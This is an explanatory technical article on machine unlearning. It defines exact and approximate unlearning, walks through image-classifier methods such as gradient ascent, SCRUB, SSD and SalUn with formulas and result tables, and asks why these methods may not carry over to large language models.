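# Do unlearning methods tested on image classifiers work on large language models?

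## What unlearning means for an image classifier and for a language model

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Retraining from scratch without that data would produce such a model, but would take as much computation as a full training run. Unlearning algorithms aim for the same result, or a close one, by adjusting the existing model. Researchers first worked on unlearning in image classifiers, networks that give each picture one label from a fixed list, and later extended it to image generators and large language models, according to *The Unseen Threat* (2026).

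The term "machine unlearning" goes back to 2015, when Cao and Yang's *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* gave several reasons why a system should be able to forget. People worried about privacy may want a service to delete their data and everything it has derived from them. The operator of an anomaly detector may need to remove training examples that an attacker planted. Privacy became an important reason mainly because of European law. In 2014 the EU's top court affirmed a "right to be forgotten" in search results, and Google removed more than 170,000 links that October, as Lehigh University's *New cybersecurity thinking, and a few well-placed calculations* recounts. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a broader right to make companies delete their personal data.

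Unlike a search index, a trained model has no entry to delete. Every example slightly shifts the same millions or billions of weights, and nobody can point to the part that came from one person. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that discarding a whole model because one contributor out of thousands withdrew would be an extreme reading of Article 17. They add that people still debate how the article applies to models at all. Unlearning researchers try to remove that contributor's influence and keep the rest of what the model learned.

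### Removing rockets from a classifier

CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny colour photographs distributed by Krizhevsky, has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. Suppose a network trained on all 100 classes has to unlearn one of them, rockets. The 500 training images of rockets are the forget set, and the other 49,500 training images are the retain set. The standard for success is the retrained reference, a network trained from scratch by the same procedure on the retain set alone.

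Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup (2023), in *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening*, tested this request on a ResNet18, a common image network with about 11 million weights. The original network labelled 80.9% of rockets correctly. The retrained reference labelled none correctly because its training data did not include the label "rocket". On the remaining classes, the reference scored 72.8%, against 76.3% for the original. With a Vision Transformer, a different architecture, the reference scored slightly higher than the original (90.1% against 88.9%).

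Some of that movement is luck. Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order, so two runs on identical data give two different networks. A strict definition of unlearning therefore compares distributions of models, not single models. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, set it out as follows. Let $D$ be the training set, $F$ the forget set and $R = D \setminus F$ the retain set. Write $\theta_R$ for the weights that come out of training on $R$, and $\theta'$ for the weights that come out of the unlearning procedure, which starts from a model trained on $D$. Unlearning is exact if

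$$\mathcal{L}(\theta') = \mathcal{L}(\theta_R),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the probability distribution over the possible results. It is approximate, with tolerance $\tau$, if

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\theta'), \mathcal{L}(\theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

for some chosen measure of distance, which may look at the weights or only at the model's outputs. One popular choice comes from differential privacy, a theory of how much a computation can reveal about any single record. It requires, for every set $S$ of possible results,

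$$\Pr[\theta' \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\theta_R \in S] + \delta,$$

and the same with $\theta'$ and $\theta_R$ exchanged. When $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, this is exact unlearning again.

Some exact methods avoid full retraining, but they generally work only if the developer organised the original training to allow for deletion. Most of the literature is about approximate unlearning, where methods usually come with a weaker guarantee than the formula describes. Foster and colleagues state that neither their method nor any they compared it with has a mathematical guarantee. In practice, experimenters adjust the weights and then measure whether the resulting model resembles the retrained reference.

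### How experimenters measure success on images

Three of the usual measures are accuracies. Accuracy on the forget set shows whether the network still classifies the forgotten pictures correctly. Accuracy on the retain set shows whether unlearning made the network worse on the training pictures it was meant to keep. Accuracy on a test set of new pictures shows whether the network still generalises.

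The other common measure is membership inference, a test that uses a model's outputs to predict whether an example was in its training data. It works because networks tend to perform better on pictures they trained on than on new ones. An attacker can train a small second model to distinguish the two groups using the network's outputs. Foster and colleagues used a logistic regression. The reported score is the share of forget-set pictures that the attack classifies as training data. For the rockets, it was 93.4% in the original network and 1.0% in the retrained reference.

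How much these numbers can reveal depends heavily on what the request is. The rocket request is an example of class forgetting, where every example of one label goes. In sample forgetting the forget set consists of individual examples from several classes, and the labels all stay in use. An intermediate case is to remove a subclass, such as the rockets from a network that only ever learned the label "vehicles". Researchers get this case from CIFAR-20, which is CIFAR-100 with its classes grouped under 20 coarser labels. Foster and colleagues ran all of these on ResNet18:

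| Forget set | Accuracy on it, original | Accuracy on it, retrained | Membership inference, original | Membership inference, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket class (CIFAR-100) | 80.9% | 0.0% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| Rockets within a vehicle label (CIFAR-20) | 79.3% | 10.7% | 89.4% | 3.9% |
| Sea pictures within an outdoor-scene label (CIFAR-20) | 96.3% | 91.5% | 90.8% | 52.1% |
| 100 random pictures (CIFAR-10) | 95.3% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 74.2% |

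Zero accuracy on the forgotten pictures is the right result only in the top row. A network trained without sea pictures still gives 91.5% of them the correct outdoor label, because it was trained on other landscapes. When 100 random pictures are forgotten, the original network and the reference have nearly the same accuracy. *Parameter-tuning-free data entry error unlearning with adaptive selective synaptic dampening* (2024) explains that a network that loses one picture of an aeroplane still has plenty of similar aeroplanes to learn from. So in sample forgetting, a method that does nothing can look excellent when judged by accuracy.

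The bottom row also shows that a membership inference score means little unless it is compared with the reference. The retrained network never saw those 100 pictures, yet the attack classified 74% of them as training data. A lower score is not always better. One method in the comparison, which retrains on random wrong labels, lowered the figure to 25%. Foster and colleagues regard this as a privacy risk, because an attacker can work out which pictures somebody wanted forgotten if the network is conspicuously wrong about them. Their example, taken from earlier work, is a network that recognises other aircraft but calls a Boeing a mushroom.

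Class forgetting avoids most of these difficulties, which probably helps explain its popularity. The target is known before any model is retrained. In *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions* (2026), a small convolutional network retrained without one or several classes scores 0% on the missing classes in all four image datasets tested.

### How a language model works

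A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. To write an answer, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, until the answer is complete.

The model has a stack of layers, often several dozen, between its input and output. Each token enters the stack as a long list of numbers, and every layer updates that list in two steps. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions in the text, so the list for "he" can include information from a name three sentences back. The feed-forward part then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the list at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

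Language models are trained in stages. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token in a text dataset of up to trillions of tokens, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller, selected set, such as questions paired with good answers. The difference matters for unlearning because a developer can list everything in a fine-tuning set. In *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, Liu (2024) considers removing fine-tuning data far more tractable than removing pretraining data.

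On paper the training objective is a close relative of the classifier's. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Class Machine Unlearning for Complex Data via Concept Inference and Data Poisoning*, put the two side by side. A classifier minimises one loss term for each picture. A language model that learns to give answer $a$ to prompt $q$ minimises a sum over the tokens of the answer,

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{|a|} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}),$$

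where $a_{<t}$ stands for the part of the answer before token $t$. A classifier picks once from a hundred labels, and a language model picks again and again from a far larger list, with each choice conditional on the ones before. After unlearning, a classifier's label for a picture may change, but the list of possible labels usually stays as it was. The range of things a language model might write has no comparable limit.

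### Removing a person from a language model

Suppose the request is to make a language model forget Stephen King, an example from Yoon and colleagues. This could cover the facts of his life, his novels, quotations from them, or discussion of the adaptations. The training text has no label that marks the relevant passages the way "rocket" marks the pictures. Liu makes the same point with the statement that Biden is the US president, which appeared throughout news articles, books and casual messages. Liu also asks whether forgetting Biden would include forgetting the colour of his cat. A classifier that has forgotten rockets will choose one of the other 99 labels, but it is unclear what a language model should say Biden is once it has forgotten that he is a politician.

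Researchers can approximate the classifier's situation by using invented people. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, consists of questions and answers about fictional authors. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all of them, then uses the unlearning method to remove some. The forget set is complete because the experimenter supplied all the data about these authors, and the retrained reference needs only another round of fine-tuning. Neither is true for a real person who appears in the pretraining data. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that the facts may come from records nobody has identified.

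### Three goals with one name

The two requests differ in aim as well as size, and people use "unlearning" for at least three aims. The first is to remove the influence of particular data, and the standard is a model retrained without that data. The second is to remove a fact, so that the model no longer states it, whichever documents it came from. The third is to remove a capability, such as answering questions that would help somebody build a biological weapon.

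In the rocket request, the three coincide. The network learned the label "rocket" only from 500 labelled pictures, so removing their influence also removes the association between picture and name and the ability to recognise a rocket. A single number, accuracy on the forgotten class, can therefore measure all three.

For language models, data removal and fact removal can require different behaviour. Suppose a newspaper asks for its articles to be withdrawn and the developer retrains the model without them. If other sites repeated the same facts, the new model will still state them, which is correct for data removal but a failure of fact removal. Bogen and colleagues add that a retrained model might even produce a deleted phone number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question about the articles passes a test of fact removal,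 but it may behave very differently from the retrained model.

Tests of unlearning usually reward a method for preserving the model's general capabilities, but this can be wrong when a capability came from the removed data. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on another company's worked solutions to mathematics problems and now has to unlearn them. If those solutions made the model better at mathematics in general, the reference model, retrained without them, would lack that improvement, so faithful data removal has to give it up too. A method that forgets the solutions but keeps the skill hasn't fully removed the data's effect, even if it scores well on a test of general performance.

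Work on classifiers mostly pursues data removal. Work on language models often pursues the other two, as its benchmarks show. TOFU compares the unlearned model with a retrained one. RWKU, which covers real-world knowledge, has no retrained reference and tests whether the model still reveals the information when questioned in different ways. WMDP counts correct answers to questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, so it measures a capability. Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for data removal and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They take seriously the objection that in many deployments only what users can extract matters, and they would accept qualified terms such as "data unlearning" and "behavior unlearning" if each had its own standard of evidence. Separate standards seem more important than the choice of terms, since a good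 score on WMDP is not evidence that any document's influence has been removed.

### The question and the candidate obstacles

Researchers disagree about how much of the classifier work carries over to language models. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* (2024) presents a method tested mainly on images and claims that it "can seamlessly extend" to language models, supporting this with an experiment on TOFU using the small model Phi-1.5. Bogen and colleagues are sceptical about the approximate methods that come with proofs, because nearly all of them were developed for supervised learning, the training on labelled examples that classifiers undergo, and do not immediately translate to generative models. The simplest heuristic, gradient ascent, reverses training so that the loss on the forget set rises. It came to language models from classifiers, as Ren,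 Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*.

The question is whether methods that bring an image classifier close to its retrained reference do the same for a language model, and if not, why. One reason they might not is that a language model's loss is computed over a sequence of tokens instead of one label. The forget set may also leave out much of the text from which the model learned the fact, and a large pretrained model usually has no retrained reference to aim at. Knowledge may be spread over many layers, or otherwise hard to find. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) gives the difficulty of tracing knowledge as the reason so few studies explain how unlearning works inside these models. The model may also forget a fact only in the wording used for unlearning, or stop giving an answer that its weights still contain. Graph neural networks, which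 classify the nodes of a network partly by looking at their neighbours, have a related problem, because a deleted node has already affected the nodes around it. Some of the gap between images and text may be unrelated to text, if the image methods looked good because class forgetting on small pictures is an easy test.

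## How the image-classifier methods work

Researchers developed the main unlearning algorithms for image classifiers between 2020 and 2023. Write $\theta_o$ for the original weights and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to label $y$ when it receives picture $x$. The usual training loss for one picture is the cross-entropy,

$$\ell(\theta; x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

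which is zero when the network is certain of the right label and grows without limit as that label's probability approaches zero. $L_F(\theta)$ and $L_R(\theta)$ are the averages of this loss over the forget set and the retain set. An ordinary training step moves the weights a little way against the gradient $\nabla L$, the list of numbers that gives how fast the loss rises with each weight. The learning rate $\eta$ sets the length of the step.

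### Training on what is left, and training in reverse

The simplest method is to keep training the network on the retain set alone:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_R(\theta).$$

This fine-tuning doesn't need the forget set, so the operator can do it even after deleting that data. Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) explain in *Amnesiac Machine Learning* that it might work because networks tend to lose what they learned from earlier examples when training continues without them, an effect known as catastrophic interference. They add that nobody can predict how long this will take. In their tests it took far too long to be practical, and even a large amount of extra training did not stop attacks from recovering information about the deleted data.

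This is unsurprising because the original network already fits the retain set, so $\nabla L_R$ is close to zero from the start, and no term in the loss penalises the network for still recognising rockets. *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2023) includes two variants in its comparison, both of which freeze the first $k$ layers. One fine-tunes the remaining layers on the retain set, and the other resets them to random values and retrains them. Resetting destroys whatever the later layers stored, but it works only if the frozen layers hold nothing specific to the forgotten pictures.

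Gradient ascent goes the other way and uses only the forget set:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla L_F(\theta).$$

Gradient ascent differs from training only in the sign of the weight update. The idea is that training on a picture moved the weights in some direction, so moving them back should undo it. This reasoning is loose, because the gradient at the end of training is not the gradient that applied when the network first learned the picture, and every later update built on the earlier ones.

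The network computes one raw score per label, then converts these scores into probabilities. An ascent step lowers the raw score of the correct label in proportion to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the network currently gives that label. For an image of a rocket, this factor is 0.01 when the network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, 0.5 at 50%, and close to 1 when it no longer recognises the rocket at all. Ascent therefore starts slowly and speeds up as it succeeds. The loss has no maximum, so the experimenter has to stop the process.

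Meanwhile the same steps move weights on which other classes depend. A common repair is to add the retain set back in and minimise

$$L_R(\theta) - c\,L_F(\theta),$$

with a constant $c$ that sets the balance. Kurmanji and colleagues call this NegGrad+ and recommend it as a baseline, since earlier papers had compared their methods only with the weaker version that trains on the forget set alone.

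### Training towards a different answer

Random relabelling gives the network something definite to learn in place of the old label. Graves and colleagues replace the label of every example in the forgotten class with a randomly chosen wrong one, then train for a few iterations on the altered dataset. To forget individual examples, they remove each one and insert a small number of copies, again with random wrong labels. The objective is

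$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta; x, y') + \sum_{(x,y)\in R} \ell(\theta; x, y), \qquad y' \neq y,$$

where $y'$ is the random label.

The network can't memorise which rocket image received which false label in only a few iterations, so the best it can do is spread its probability evenly over the wrong labels, about 1% for each of the other 99 in CIFAR-100. The average loss on the forget set is then $\log 99$, or about 4.6, and changing the predictions further doesn't reduce it. Gradient ascent has no equivalent point at which changing the predictions stops improving its objective.

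Relabelling needs a short list of labels from which to draw a wrong one. It also assumes that a network that never learned a class would spread its predictions evenly across the labels, which is doubtful. A network that never trained on rockets would probably assign them to whichever remaining classes they resemble. The mismatch is worse when the aim is to forget individual examples, since a network retrained without them still classifies most of them correctly.

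The name "amnesiac" is used for two different methods. Foster and colleagues use it in their comparison for relabelling, which Graves and colleagues simply call "unlearning". Graves and colleagues use "amnesiac unlearning" for a method in which the operator records during training how each batch of examples changed the weights, and later subtracts the changes from every batch that contained deleted data. The subtraction is only approximate, because the updates from later batches would have been different without the subtracted ones. The method suits the deletion of a single record, which appears in few batches.

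Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replace the random label with the whole output of an untrained network. Their method uses three networks of the same design. The "student" starts as a copy of the original and is the only one whose weights change. The "competent teacher" is the original itself, and the "incompetent teacher" has random weights. Both teachers only supply target probabilities. The loss measures how far the student is from each target with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

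$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. For a picture $x$, with $u = 1$ if it belongs to the forget set and $u = 0$ otherwise, the loss is

$$(1-u)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{comp}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big) + u\,\mathrm{KL}\big(T_{\text{incomp}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\big).$$

Training uses the whole forget set and a small sample of the retain set. The loss doesn't use labels, so the method needs only the pictures and a record of which ones to forget. Random targets on the forget set can harm the student's performance on other pictures, and the competent teacher is used to preserve it.

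The method works to the extent that an untrained network is a good model of not knowing. Chundawat and colleagues are aware of the difficulty, and the example of the Boeing misclassified as a mushroom comes from their paper. They argue that random outputs give less away than consistently wrong ones. They also propose a measure that avoids the retrained reference, called zero retrain forgetting, or ZRF. For $n$ forgotten pictures and an unlearned model $M$,

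$$\mathrm{ZRF} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{JS}\big(M(x_i), T_{\text{incomp}}(x_i)\big),$$

where JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is a symmetrical relative of the KL divergence. A score near 1 means that the model's predictions on the forgotten pictures are about as random as an untrained network's. That isn't the goal, and Chundawat and colleagues suggest aiming for the score the model gets on a test set it never trained on.

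ZRF is poorly suited to evaluating this method, because the training loss pulls the student towards the same network that ZRF compares it with. After forgetting the rocket subclass, the unlearned ResNet18 scored 0.99 and the retrained one 0.93, so the method had made the network's predictions on rockets more random than retraining without rockets would have. A network can also have low accuracy on a class without having fully forgotten it. In *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), incompetent-teacher unlearning left accuracy at 0% on eight of the ten classes tested, and one relearning procedure brought all ten back to between 70% and 98%.

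### SCRUB: moving away from the original network

Kurmanji and colleagues also train a student against the original network, but without a second teacher. Let

$$d(x;\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_o}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

be the distance between the original network's probabilities for a picture and the student's. Their method, SCRUB, minimises

$$\frac{\alpha}{|R|}\sum_{x \in R} d(x;\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{|R|}\sum_{(x,y)\in R} \ell(\theta;x,y) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{x\in F} d(x;\theta).$$

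Because the last term is subtracted, training pushes the student away from the original on forgotten pictures. The other two terms, with adjustable weights $\alpha$ and $\gamma$, keep the student close to the original on retained pictures and accurate about their labels.

Kurmanji and colleagues arrived at the three terms by trial and error. When they trained with the forget term alone, accuracy on the retain set fell as well. When they added all three terms into one loss, it oscillated, because a step that helped on one set of pictures often hurt on the other. They therefore alternate between a pass through the forget set, which moves the student away from the original model (the max-step), and a pass through the retain set, which moves the student back towards the original on those pictures (the min-step). After several rounds, a few extra min-steps repair any remaining damage to accuracy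 on the retain set. Training stops when the error on the forget set has risen and the error on the retain set has not.

The incompetent teacher method gives the student target probabilities for the forget set, whereas SCRUB only trains it to move far from its original ones. This usually results in a very high error on the forget set. Kurmanji and colleagues regard this as correct for some purposes, such as removing mislabelled training pictures or a bias that the network should never reproduce. For privacy it is a flaw, because the high error singles out the forgotten pictures.

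Their remedy for privacy requests is a rewind. During SCRUB training the operator saves a copy of the network after each epoch (one full round of training). The operator also sets aside some validation pictures from the same distribution as the forget set but outside the training data. Suppose the request covers 100 of the 5,000 aeroplanes in CIFAR-10, and the error on those 100 after four successive epochs is 3%, 9%, 20% and 45%. If the final network gets 10% of the held-out aeroplanes wrong, the operator goes back to the copy from the second epoch, where the error on the forgotten aeroplanes was 9%. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

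The held-out pictures stand in for the retrained reference. No version of the network trained on them, so it can only get them right by generalising, and a network that had never trained on the 100 forgotten aeroplanes should do about as well on those. When a whole class must be forgotten, the final network also fails on held-out pictures of that class, so the target error is near the maximum and there is little to rewind. In the main membership inference comparison on CIFAR-10, the rewind made a difference in one case, when the network had to forget only part of a class. It lowered the attacker's accuracy from 78% to 59%, compared with 54% for the retrained network and 50% for guessing.

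SCRUB comes with no guarantee. Kurmanji and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of faces, each with ten classes, and named language models as future work.

### SSD: shrinking specialised weights

Selective Synaptic Dampening (SSD), from Foster and colleagues, involves no further training. It finds the weights that matter unusually much for the forget set and shrinks them in a single pass. To find them it uses Fisher importance, an estimate of how strongly a weight affects the predictions on a given dataset. For weight $i$ and dataset $A$,

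$$I_{A,i} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in A}\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2\right].$$

For each example, the method computes how fast the log-probability of the correct label changes as weight $i$ changes (the gradient), squares it, and averages the squares over the dataset. Near the minimum of the training loss, this average approximates the second derivative of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises if the weight moves. For a whole network, squared gradients take much less computation than second derivatives.

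Foster and colleagues build up their rule from a crude version. One could set to zero every weight with any importance for the forget set, but that would be most of the network. A better rule zeroes weight $i$ only if $I_{F,i} > \alpha I_{R,i}$, so that it has to be $\alpha$ times as important for the forget set as for the retain set. This still treats a weight just over the line like one far beyond it. The final rule therefore shrinks the selected weights by different amounts:

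$$\theta_i' = \begin{cases} \beta_i\,\theta_i & \text{if } I_{F,i} > \alpha I_{D,i},\\ \theta_i & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases} \qquad \beta_i = \min\left(\frac{\lambda I_{D,i}}{I_{F,i}},\, 1\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the selection threshold and $\lambda$ the dampening constant.

With $\alpha = 10$ and $\lambda = 1$, a weight with importance 0.6 on the forget set and 0.05 on all the data has a ratio of 12, which is above the threshold. SSD multiplies it by $0.05/0.6 \approx 0.083$, which reduces it to about 8% of its value. A weight with importance 0.6 on the forget set and 0.2 on all the data has a ratio of 3. SSD leaves it unchanged because, although it matters just as much for the rockets, it matters too much for the rest of the data.

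With these settings, dampening changes abruptly at a ratio of 10. A weight above that ratio keeps less than a tenth of its value, while a weight with a ratio of 9.9 keeps all of it. A dampening constant of 10 would remove the jump, but it would leave the first weight in the example at 83% of its value. Someone has to choose both constants for each model, balancing forgetting against damage to what the model should retain.

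The final rule compares the forget set with $D$, all the training data, instead of the retain set used in the earlier version. This is more practical because the retain set changes with every deletion request, whereas the operator can compute $I_D$ once after training, store it and discard the data. In a test with the rocket subclass, computing $I_D$ in advance cut computing time by about 84%. Foster and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the forget set is normally a tiny part of the data, so the importances for $D$ and the retain set are nearly identical.

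This substitution limits the ratio $I_F/I_D$ to at most $|D|/|F|$, because $D$ includes the forget set and $I_D$ therefore cannot be smaller than the forget set's contribution to the average. The rockets are 1% of CIFAR-100, so their limit is 100, which leaves plenty of room for a threshold. A whole class of CIFAR-10 is 10% of the data, so the limit is 10, and a threshold of 10 would select nothing. In *A Comparative Study of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Image and Text Classification*, Safa, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2024) used a threshold of 15 for ResNet18 and 25 for a Vision Transformer, both with a dampening constant of 1. For MARBERT, an Arabic text classifier that they trained to predict hotel ratings from 1 to 5, they set the constant to 1.45 and varied the threshold from 2 to 14 depending on the rating to be forgotten.

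SSD assumes that some weights specialise. Foster and colleagues cite evidence that large networks memorise particular training examples and that weights in later layers respond to specific features. They distinguish recognising that a picture contains a person, which the model should still do after unlearning, from recognising that the person is Jane Smith. When the forget set is a random sample of the data, its importances are much like those of the rest of the data, so the ratios stay near 1 and SSD finds almost no weights to change.

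### SalUn: relabelling under a mask

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, also single out certain weights, but then they train them. First they compute the gradient of the forget-set loss at the original weights and compare the size of each entry with a threshold $\gamma$:

$$m = \mathbb{1}\big(|\nabla L_F(\theta_o)| \geq \gamma\big).$$

The resulting mask has a 1 for each weight the forget set is sensitive to and a 0 for the rest. They found that the median gradient size works well enough as the threshold, so half the weights can change and half stay frozen. If four weights had gradients of 0.5, 0.02, −0.3 and 0.1, the median size would be 0.2, and the mask would let only the weights with gradients of 0.5 and −0.3 change.

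The second step is random relabelling, restricted to the unfrozen weights. With $\theta_u = \theta_o + m \odot \Delta\theta$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, SalUn solves

$$\min_{\Delta\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F,\; y'\neq y}\big[\ell(\theta_u; x, y')\big] + \alpha\,L_R(\theta_u).$$

It needs the forget set with its labels, the retain set, and a value for $\alpha$, which here weights the retain loss.

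SalUn's mask is much less selective than SSD's method because it ignores the retain set. It selects a weight that is vital to rockets even if that weight is also vital to everything else. The retain loss in the second step protects the other classes. Fan and colleagues justify the mask with evidence that networks are modular to some extent, meaning that parts of them can be updated independently. The mask can also be added to other methods. Adding it to influence-function unlearning made the results less sensitive to the choice of settings.

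### Influence functions and sparsity

Influence functions come from statistics, and the idea is to estimate where training would have ended without certain examples. If the loss is shaped like a bowl around the original weights, one step gets there:

$$\theta' \approx \theta_o + \frac{1}{N} H^{-1} \sum_{(x,y)\in F} \nabla \ell(\theta_o; x, y),$$

where $N$ is the number of training examples and $H$ is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the average loss. The gradient gives the pull that the forgotten examples exerted, and $H^{-1}$ converts that pull into a distance.

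A one-weight model shows how accurate this approximation can be. Suppose the model's weight is the average of ten numbers, which is 5, and we want to remove the number 14. With the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - z)^2$ for each number $z$, the Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the removed number is $5 - 14 = -9$. The formula gives $5 - 9/10 = 4.1$, close to the true average of the other nine numbers, 4.0.

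For a ResNet18, the Hessian has more than $10^{14}$ entries, so researchers approximate it, often with Fisher information. The loss of a deep network is also not convex. Kurmanji and colleagues suspect that methods in this family disappoint because the right weights after unlearning may lie too far from the original ones for a local estimate to reach. Fan and colleagues found that the results of influence unlearning varied widely depending on how they set the approximation.

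Sparsity methods bring back fine-tuning with an extra ingredient. *SalUn*'s main baseline of this kind is the $\ell_1$-sparse method, which adds a penalty on the total size of the weights:

$$\min_\theta\; L_R(\theta) + \gamma \lVert\theta\rVert_1.$$

The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with constant force. The retain loss counteracts this pull on weights that help on the retain set, while weights that helped only on the forget set shrink towards zero. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes the approach as fine-tuning on the retain set combined with pruning, the removal of weights. Alon and Dar (2025) point out in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?* that the method never uses the forget set. The resulting network has many weights at or near zero and may perform less well.

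### What the methods have in common

Most of these algorithms are fragments of a single update rule. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* asks which small step would bring the current network's outputs closest to those of the retrained reference, and arrives at approximately

$$\Delta\theta \approx -\eta\Big[\,p_F\, H_F H_R^{-1}\big(-\nabla L_F\big) + p_R\,\nabla L_R\Big],$$

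where $p_F$ and $p_R$ are the shares of the data in the forget and retain sets, and $H_F$ and $H_R$ are the Hessians on each set. (The derivation also gives each forgotten example its own weight within $L_F$.) Fine-tuning keeps only the retain term. Gradient ascent keeps only the forget term and drops the matrix in front of it. Relabelling and the incompetent teacher replace ascent with another way of raising the loss on the forget set.

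The matrix $H_F H_R^{-1}$ enlarges the step for weights that matter to the forget set and reduces it for weights that matter to the retain set. SalUn's mask is a rough substitute for this matrix. Keeping only the diagonal entries and estimating them by Fisher importance gives the ratio $I_F/I_R$ for each weight, which SSD started from before it replaced the retain set with all the data. Two groups reached nearly the same quantity by different routes, which is some reason to take it seriously. But the derivation evaluates both Hessians at the retrained network, which unlearning is meant to avoid training. In practice, developers have to compute the Hessians at the original weights and assume that the difference is small.

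All of this was built with classifiers in mind, and five assumptions run through it. Each is open to test on a language model.

1. The forget set is complete. The algorithms act on the examples they receive. If some rockets stayed in the retain set by mistake, the retain term in SCRUB or SalUn would keep teaching the network to recognise them.

2. There is a small, fixed set of labels. Relabelling has to draw a wrong label from somewhere. When Fan and colleagues extended SalUn to image generators, which have no labels as outputs, they had to pair the forgotten concept with a picture of something else.

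3. The weights are separable, so that changing some of them affects the forget set much more than the rest. SSD states this openly and the others need a version of it. Alon and Dar trained classifiers of different widths and found that unlearning usually worked best in networks large enough to fit at least 99.9% of their training pictures. Those networks could change their labels in small regions around the forgotten pictures and stay the same elsewhere. A language model doesn't fit its pretraining text nearly so closely, so it is unclear whether the finding applies.

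4. Each input has one output. Changing the probabilities for a picture of a rocket settles what the network will answer, and there is no second step at which the old answer could return. Fan and colleagues met a harder case in a diffusion model, which builds a picture over many steps. When they tried to remove aeroplanes from it, gradient ascent and relabelling spoiled pictures of other things, while fine-tuning and the sparse method left the aeroplanes in. A retrained model had neither problem.

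5. A retrained reference is affordable. None of the algorithms needs one to run, but researchers need one to find out whether a threshold, a learning rate or a stopping point was right. For Fan and colleagues, retraining a ResNet-18 without a tenth of CIFAR-10 took 43 minutes, against under 3 minutes for SalUn. The substitutes, such as SCRUB's rewind, depend on held-out data of the same kind as the forget set.

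## What the same methods score on images and on text

A clean test would run the same algorithm on an image classifier and a language model, tune it with equal care for both, and compare each result with a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. The published comparisons fall short in different ways. Safa and colleagues ran the same methods on images and text, but their text model is a classifier that picks one of five labels. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran SCRUB and SSD on a model that generates text, but had no retrained model for comparison. *Unified Gradient-Based Machine Unlearning with Remain Geometry Enhancement* includes retrained models of both kinds, but only a few methods were run on both.

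### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Safa and colleagues compared SSD, SCRUB, the incompetent teacher, random relabelling and UNSIR. UNSIR computes a noise pattern that maximises the network's error on the class to be forgotten. It then trains the network briefly on that noise, which damages its ability to recognise the class, and restores its performance on the other classes with some training on retained pictures.

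The two image networks were a ResNet18 and a Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts a picture into patches, treats them as tokens, and processes them with the same kind of layers as a language model. Both networks had to unlearn the rocket class of CIFAR-100. Accuracies are relative to the original network's on the same pictures, so 100% means that a network is as accurate after unlearning as before.

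| Method | ResNet18, rockets | ResNet18, other classes | ViT, rockets | ViT, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference | 0% | 95.0% | 0% | 105.5% |
| SSD | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 100.0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 100.0% | 0% | 102.9% |
| Incompetent teacher | 0% | 97.8% | 11.5% | 98.2% |
| Random relabelling | 0% | 97.8% | 0% | 108.3% |
| UNSIR | 44.0% | 97.2% | 0% | 102.3% |

Every method except UNSIR reduced the ResNet18's accuracy on rockets to zero, and every method except the incompetent teacher did the same for the ViT, which is a transformer. So the transformer architecture alone can't be why these algorithms fail on language models, at least when the request is to forget a whole class.

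Some scores exceed 100% because, according to Safa and colleagues, the ViT was pretrained on other data and had not finished learning CIFAR-100 when unlearning began, so any further training made it more accurate. SSD involves no training and did not make it more accurate. Some of the differences in the last column therefore reflect how much further training a method includes rather than how precisely it forgets.

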